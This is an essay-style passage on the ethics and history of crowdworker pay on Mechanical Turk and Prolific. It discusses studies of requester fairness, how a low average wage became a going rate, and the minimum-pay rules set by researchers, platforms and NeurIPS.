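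Most of the rules that workers objected to would be sensible if they applied to machines. For example, a requester doesn't need to explain to a server why its output was discarded. Silberman argued that a requester who thinks of workers as machines has trouble understanding why they complain. Two of the requesters Irani spoke to fit this description. Dahn Tamir, who posted work on a large scale, said that the time spent looking at a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay. Rick, the chief executive of a crowdsourcing start-up, treated a large number of complaints as a sign that the software for checking answers needed revision. The company might then revise the software, but it rarely changed the original decisions.

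Cost alone could explain much of this. Even a requester who saw workers entirely as people would find it expensive to answer a thousand emails about two-cent tasks. But cost is a poor explanation for typing "X" as the reason for a rejection, since one sentence could have covered a whole batch.

Silberman thought workers cared about reasonable treatment as well as earnings. One worker wrote, "I don't care about the penny I didn't earn", and was angry that Amazon took requesters' money without dealing with the injustices on its site. An interviewee wanted requesters to respond within 24 hours and give a reason for every rejection. Another worker would have let non-profits and student researchers pay less, but described requesters who paid under a dollar an hour as thieves. On Turker Nation, someone proposed that Amazon suspend any task reported twice for rule violations until it had investigated,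 then wondered whether two reports were too few and suggested ten or fifty.

*Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* suggests that workers were more concerned with what was "fair" and "reasonable" than with maximising their earnings at requesters' expense, though some did submit careless work to save time. The evidence is mostly what workers told sympathetic researchers, and people tend to describe themselves as reasonable. Still, people who work mainly for money, as most of these workers did, can also care about fairness and resent losing even a penny without explanation.

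### Were online employers less fair than others?

Horton (2010), in *The Condition of the Turking Class*, reached a more favourable view of requesters. In December 2009 Horton, then at Harvard, paid 200 workers 12 cents each to answer one of two randomly assigned questions. One group estimated what percentage of employers in their home country treated workers honestly and fairly, and the other estimated the same for Mechanical Turk requesters.

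In the 192 usable answers, workers estimated on average that about 64% of employers at home and a little over 69% of requesters were fair. The difference was 5.2 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 points in favour of employers at home to 12 points in favour of requesters. This does not show that workers thought requesters fairer, but it makes it unlikely that these workers thought them much less fair. Opinions of requesters were also more polarised, with about 44% of the workers who rated them thinking that over 80% were fair, compared with 22% for employers at home. Horton concluded that "rampant exploitation is a mis-characterization".

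Horton acknowledged that workers might flatter requesters because a requester was asking, that people with bad experiences might already have quit, and that perceived fairness is not actual fairness. The survey also admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, which would have excluded the worker with ten rejections. Horton doubted that this mattered much, because changing the cutoff in earlier experiments had barely changed how many people took part, which suggested that most workers had high scores. If so, requesters rejected at most one in twenty of most workers' tasks. Workers may have complained about rejections so much because even rare ones could do a lot of damage.

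Silberman called Horton's paper a substantial contribution to a subject that crowdsourcing researchers had neglected, but noted that it was under three pages long, had not appeared in a journal or at a conference, and did not examine what workers meant by fairness. Horton later published it in *Economics Letters*, in April 2011. The criticism about fairness still stands, because a worker who answered "69%" could have been thinking of pay, rejections, unanswered messages or all three.

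Horton's result is compatible with the Bill of Rights complaints. Workers who considered 69% of requesters fair still thought nearly a third were not. Horton's question also counted every requester equally, regardless of how much work each posted. In a 2015 study that Silberman and Irani cite, 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks, so a worker's experience depended heavily on how those few behaved.

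## What do researchers owe the crowdworkers they pay?

Near the end of the demographic paper, Ross and colleagues raised questions for the many requesters who were academics. People who try out software in a laboratory might do so a few times a month, but a Mechanical Turk worker could take part in studies all day and live on the pay. Ross and colleagues asked what made a study ethical under those conditions, and whether taking part in so many studies affected the results. They also asked whether researchers who built people's answers into software should rely on low pay, or even try to push it lower. They left these questions open, and thought their field mostly lacked the concepts to answer them because it was used to discussing design rather than livelihoods.

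### Volunteers who need the money

In research ethics, a study participant is considered a volunteer who can leave at any time. Workers on Mechanical Turk could also leave, by returning the task, but they got nothing for the time they had already spent. That loss matters much more to someone who needs the money for rent than to someone filling an evening. In *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms*, Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research suggesting that crowdworkers may feel pressure to finish surveys they want to leave. They argue that science now has a "double morality", in which people who take part through a platform have almost none of the recognised rights of people who take part in person.

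In *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, published by Brookings, the political scientist Vanessa Williamson describes an extreme case. "Marjorie", a 53-year-old in Indiana who could not work after a bad fall, had completed over 8,000 surveys. She spent about eight hours a day on them and made roughly $100 a month. Even if she worked only 20 days a month, she earned about 63 cents an hour. She could refuse any particular survey but hardly all of them, so it seems more accurate to call her a badly paid worker than a volunteer.

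Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,094 American workers for *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* and found that the workers' finances resembled those of the general population. Most did not find requesters abusive, and they said they would not trade the site's flexibility for less than $25 an hour. The researchers all worked for CloudResearch, which helps researchers run such studies, and they disclosed this. Their sampling was better than most because they drew people at random from everyone who had recently done a task through the company.

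But the survey set out to represent all workers, not just those who do most of the work. About 35% of the workers on the site had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and 11% had completed more than 5,000. Moss and colleagues point out that the most active workers fill up ordinary studies before others see them. A researcher's respondents could therefore depend on the money much more than the average worker does.

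How workers' experience affects validity depends on the study. A worker who has seen an experiment before may guess its purpose, but a practised worker may also follow instructions better. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) admitted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks, to get workers with a good track record who could write confidently under time pressure. It also barred anyone who had taken its first study from the second.

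Pay can also distort a sample. Aksoy and Nevo (2025), in *Unlocking Insights into Prolific*, found that the lowest hourly wage people would accept was strongly correlated with their economic and social characteristics. A study that pays very little therefore recruits people with particular characteristics, which may bias its results.

### Engineering ethics and Taylorism

The question about pushing pay down arises because a system built on human answers may be practical only if the answers are cheap. Making a computation cheaper is normally good engineering, but when people do the computing, it usually means paying them less.

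In *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, Silberman, Irani and Ross connected this problem to engineering ethics, the debate over what engineers and designers owe the people their work affects. They noted that this debate was at least forty years old. They also wrote that human computation had brought Taylorism to information work. Taylorism, or "scientific management", is named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who wanted managers to study and time each step of a job and then tell workers exactly how to do it. The comparison fits Mechanical Turk fairly well, since the requester designed the task and set its time limit and price, and the worker only carried it out. Silberman and his co-authors added that readers had a selfish reason to care, since many of them might end up doing this kind of work.

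Silberman and his coauthors denied, however, that workers would be better off without Mechanical Turk. In late 2009 a worker on Turker Nation worried that Amazon might close the site because of spam, and another replied, "Please don't say that :(". They accepted the standard economic argument that people make a deal because it leaves both of them better off, but objected that it does not explain how a worker came to be in a position where such a deal was an improvement. Amazon and the requesters had designed some of the conditions workers faced and could design them differently.

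### How an average became a going rate

In *Responsible research with crowds* (2017; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018), Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues write that other researchers cited the group's average of just under $2 an hour to justify paying similar wages. The article gives no examples, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

In 2015 Silberman, Ross and Irani, who had co-written the demographic paper, publicly asked researchers to stop citing it, along with Rochelle LaPlante, a professional crowdworker, and Kristy Milland of Turker Nation. The paper's five authors and LaPlante then wrote the 2018 article, which followed the request by describing the paper's findings without citing it. They explained that the average was eight years old and came from a sample that might not be representative, and that they had never endorsed it as a wage. Moss and colleagues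 still cited the paper in 2023, though for what it reported about dependence on the site.

Horton's similar experience makes the group's account easier to believe. He recalls in *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations* that he and Lydia Chilton estimated the median worker would accept $1.38 an hour for one very unusual task. The estimate was almost an afterthought and relied on strong assumptions. Seven years later Horton was still seeing the figure on Twitter, and he apologised to workers for "a silly number that shouldn't anchor wages".

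*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) gives $1.38 as the median wage in 2010, but that figure was Horton and Chilton's estimate of what people would accept, not what they earned. The 2021 study's researchers paid over $22 an hour, but remarked that this could look excessive by the site's customs.

An average wage can't show whether requesters have been paying enough, and using it as a target can lower it. Suppose three requesters buy equal amounts of work at $1, $2 and $3 an hour, for an average of $2. If the requester paying $3 cuts its rate to $2 and the others change nothing, the average falls to $1.67, and the next researcher who looks up the going rate will find that lower figure.

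The answer also depends on whether typical pay is measured across requesters or workers. Hara and colleagues found that the average requester paid over $11 an hour while the median worker earned about $2, because low-paying requesters posted much more work. A researcher who matched the average requester's pay would have paid more than five times what the median worker earned.

### The case for paying the minimum wage

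Silberman and colleagues recommended that researchers pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage where the researchers are based, rather than the $2 figure. They argued that most crowdworkers work mainly for money and that a significant minority depend on the income. As contractors, crowdworkers had no guaranteed minimum wage, but research ethics often requires more than the law does. Workers had asked for minimum pay in 2014, in guidelines for academic requesters. The article also cites research suggesting that better pay produces better work.

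These are good reasons to pay more than $2 an hour. They are weaker reasons for using the minimum wage where the researcher is, which the article calls only "a defensible lower limit". The rule is easy to apply because researchers know their own minimum wage and don't have to find out where each worker lives. It also stops a university in a rich country from saving money by hiring in a poor one. But it works badly in the other direction, because a university in India could pay American workers the Indian minimum and still comply.

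Under the other guidelines, researchers should treat crowdworkers at least as well as a colleague in the same room, answer their questions quickly and respectfully, and fix faulty tasks when workers report them. They should also reverse mistaken rejections and, if a task takes longer than expected, make up the difference with bonuses. The article acknowledges that Mechanical Turk made some of this difficult. A requester who had underpaid a few hundred people had to send the bonuses one at a time or use command-line tools, which most requesters could not use.

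The authors also asked institutional review boards, the university committees that approve research on people, to recognise that crowdworkers take part in studies primarily as workers, and to consider the position that researchers should generally pay them at least the minimum wage. Williamson's experience shows why they thought this necessary. As a graduate student at Harvard, she paid hundreds of poor Americans the equivalent of about $2 an hour, legally and with the ethics board's approval. She later sent bonuses to over 1,400 participants to bring their pay up to $10 an hour.

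### Workers who opposed wage rules

Some workers objected to press articles that called for reform. Silberman quoted them in the 2013 newsletter on crowdwork ethics. Spamgirl, of Turker Nation, expected requesters to "flee for the hills" if laws regulated hourly wages, and asked journalists to leave workers alone. Another member, major40, complained about "another idiot professor" and predicted that government involvement would lead to lower pay.

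Silberman took the objection seriously and thought it came mostly from fear of losing work. He quoted the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote in 1962 that being exploited by capitalists could be less miserable than not being exploited at all. He wrote that Mechanical Turk was far better than nothing, especially for people who could not work outside the home. But a worker could oppose regulation and still find the conditions hard to bear. In a 2010 interview that Silberman also quoted, spamgirl professed to love the work but hoped to have forgotten the site in ten years, and described having to "work so hard to make enough just to EAT".

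Silberman conceded that the easy critiques of Mechanical Turk "do not hold up." Many critics called it a digital sweatshop and assumed that sweatshops were bad, but economists and journalists of various political views, including Paul Krugman and Nicholas Kristof, had defended real sweatshops on principle, so the comparison did not settle anything. Silberman also wrote that researchers had no working definition of exploitation. He was sure that something was wrong but admitted that he could not say exactly what. He wanted researchers to work that out first, and then to design and run alternatives.

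The workers' fear was a reasonable objection to a legal minimum wage, which would have covered every requester, including companies that bought millions of answers worth a cent or two each. Some of those companies would probably have bought fewer answers or none, and the workers with the fewest alternatives would have lost the most.

This objection is much less convincing against the 2018 guidelines, which asked researchers to voluntarily raise what they paid workers. Williamson calculated that raising the pay for a three-minute survey of 800 people from 20 cents to 50 would cost $240 more, before Amazon's fees. A researcher with only the original $160 could survey 320 people at the higher rate, so the other 480 would each miss out on 20 cents. But workers as a group would still receive $160, and they would earn it in 16 hours instead of 40. The researcher would lose the most, because the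 sample would be smaller.

Requesters who pay badly can ignore a voluntary standard. In *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021), Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock reported that wages had not meaningfully increased despite growing awareness of the problem. Most of the academics they surveyed said they would publicly commit to a minimum hourly rate, so they built a prototype website, the Crowdsourcing Wage Pledge, where researchers could make that commitment for each project. Like the 2010 authors, they did not ask anyone to leave Mechanical Turk, because that would have hurt the people who relied on it.

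Workers who distrusted regulation did not necessarily think the pay was fine. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that most researchers accepted the minimum wage as a baseline, while workers commonly asked for $15 an hour. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the hourly rate workers considered acceptable for studies that run over a long period averaged about $13 on Mechanical Turk and $10.50 on Prolific, which specialises in recruiting research participants.

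### What researchers pay now

As of November 2026, Prolific required researchers to pay at least $8 or £6 an hour and recommended $12 or £9. If people take longer than the researcher estimated and the hourly rate falls below the minimum, Prolific flags the study and provides a tool for topping up everyone's pay. The 2018 article had called for platforms to provide something close to this.

Prolific's minimum pay is low, though. Eight dollars is just above the American federal minimum of $7.25, and £6 is about half the British minimum for adults. Prolific's guidance cites Aksoy and Nevo for the view that researchers need to pay about $12.50 an hour for short studies and $16 for half-hour ones to avoid a biased sample. When the company raised its minimum in 2022, for the first time since 2014, Haycraft Mee (2022) wrote in *We've increased the minimum participant reward* that it did not intend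 to be participants' main source of income. Mechanical Turk's history suggests that some people will depend on a platform even if its owner doesn't intend them to.

Recent studies report paying far more than $2 an hour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a target of $15 an hour on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports paying $12 an hour and justifies the rate as above the federal minimum. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports about $12 an hour for one study and $20 for another. These are only a few examples, and researchers who pay badly have less reason to publish the figure.

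An hourly target also hides differences between workers, because nearly all studies pay a flat fee. The $15 target was based on the median time in a pilot study. If the main study took about as long, the slower half of participants earned less than $15 an hour. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) found that a flat fee based on the British minimum wage left 23.5% of workers below the intended rate. One of their remedies was to pay bonuses afterwards.

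Professional bodies have been slow to make rules about what researchers owe crowdworkers. *Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the ethics codes of scholarly associations and found that few mentioned platform work. The Association of Internet Researchers acknowledged that pay was poor but gave no concrete recommendations. Yang and colleagues, who included two members of Turkopticon, proposed that researchers pay a living wage or, where none exists, follow the standards of the country where their institution is based. They also wanted researchers to allow for slow internet connections and the time it takes to read instructions. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) describes psychology as having already developed common requirements for crowdsourced research.

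NeurIPS, a leading conference on artificial intelligence, has gone further than most. Its 2026 handbook requires researchers who use crowdsourcing to pay at least the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out", and they can lose their publication if they don't. This differs from the 2018 recommendation, and in some countries the difference is very large. When Molina and colleagues interviewed workers in 2021, Venezuela's minimum wage had fallen to as little as $3.50 a month, or about two cents an hour for full-time work. A researcher could pay a Venezuelan worker five cents an hour and satisfy the handbook's wording. Molina and colleagues paid their Latin American respondents $5.50 for a survey that took 29 minutes on average.

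The conference's own checklist for authors has the rule worded differently: the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector", which could mean the researcher's country or the worker's. The checklist question is only whether a paper gives details of compensation, so authors can truthfully answer "yes" whatever they paid. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) answered "yes" and reported paying two raters on Prolific £9 an hour. That was the platform's recommended rate, but the British minimum wage for adults was by then over £12.
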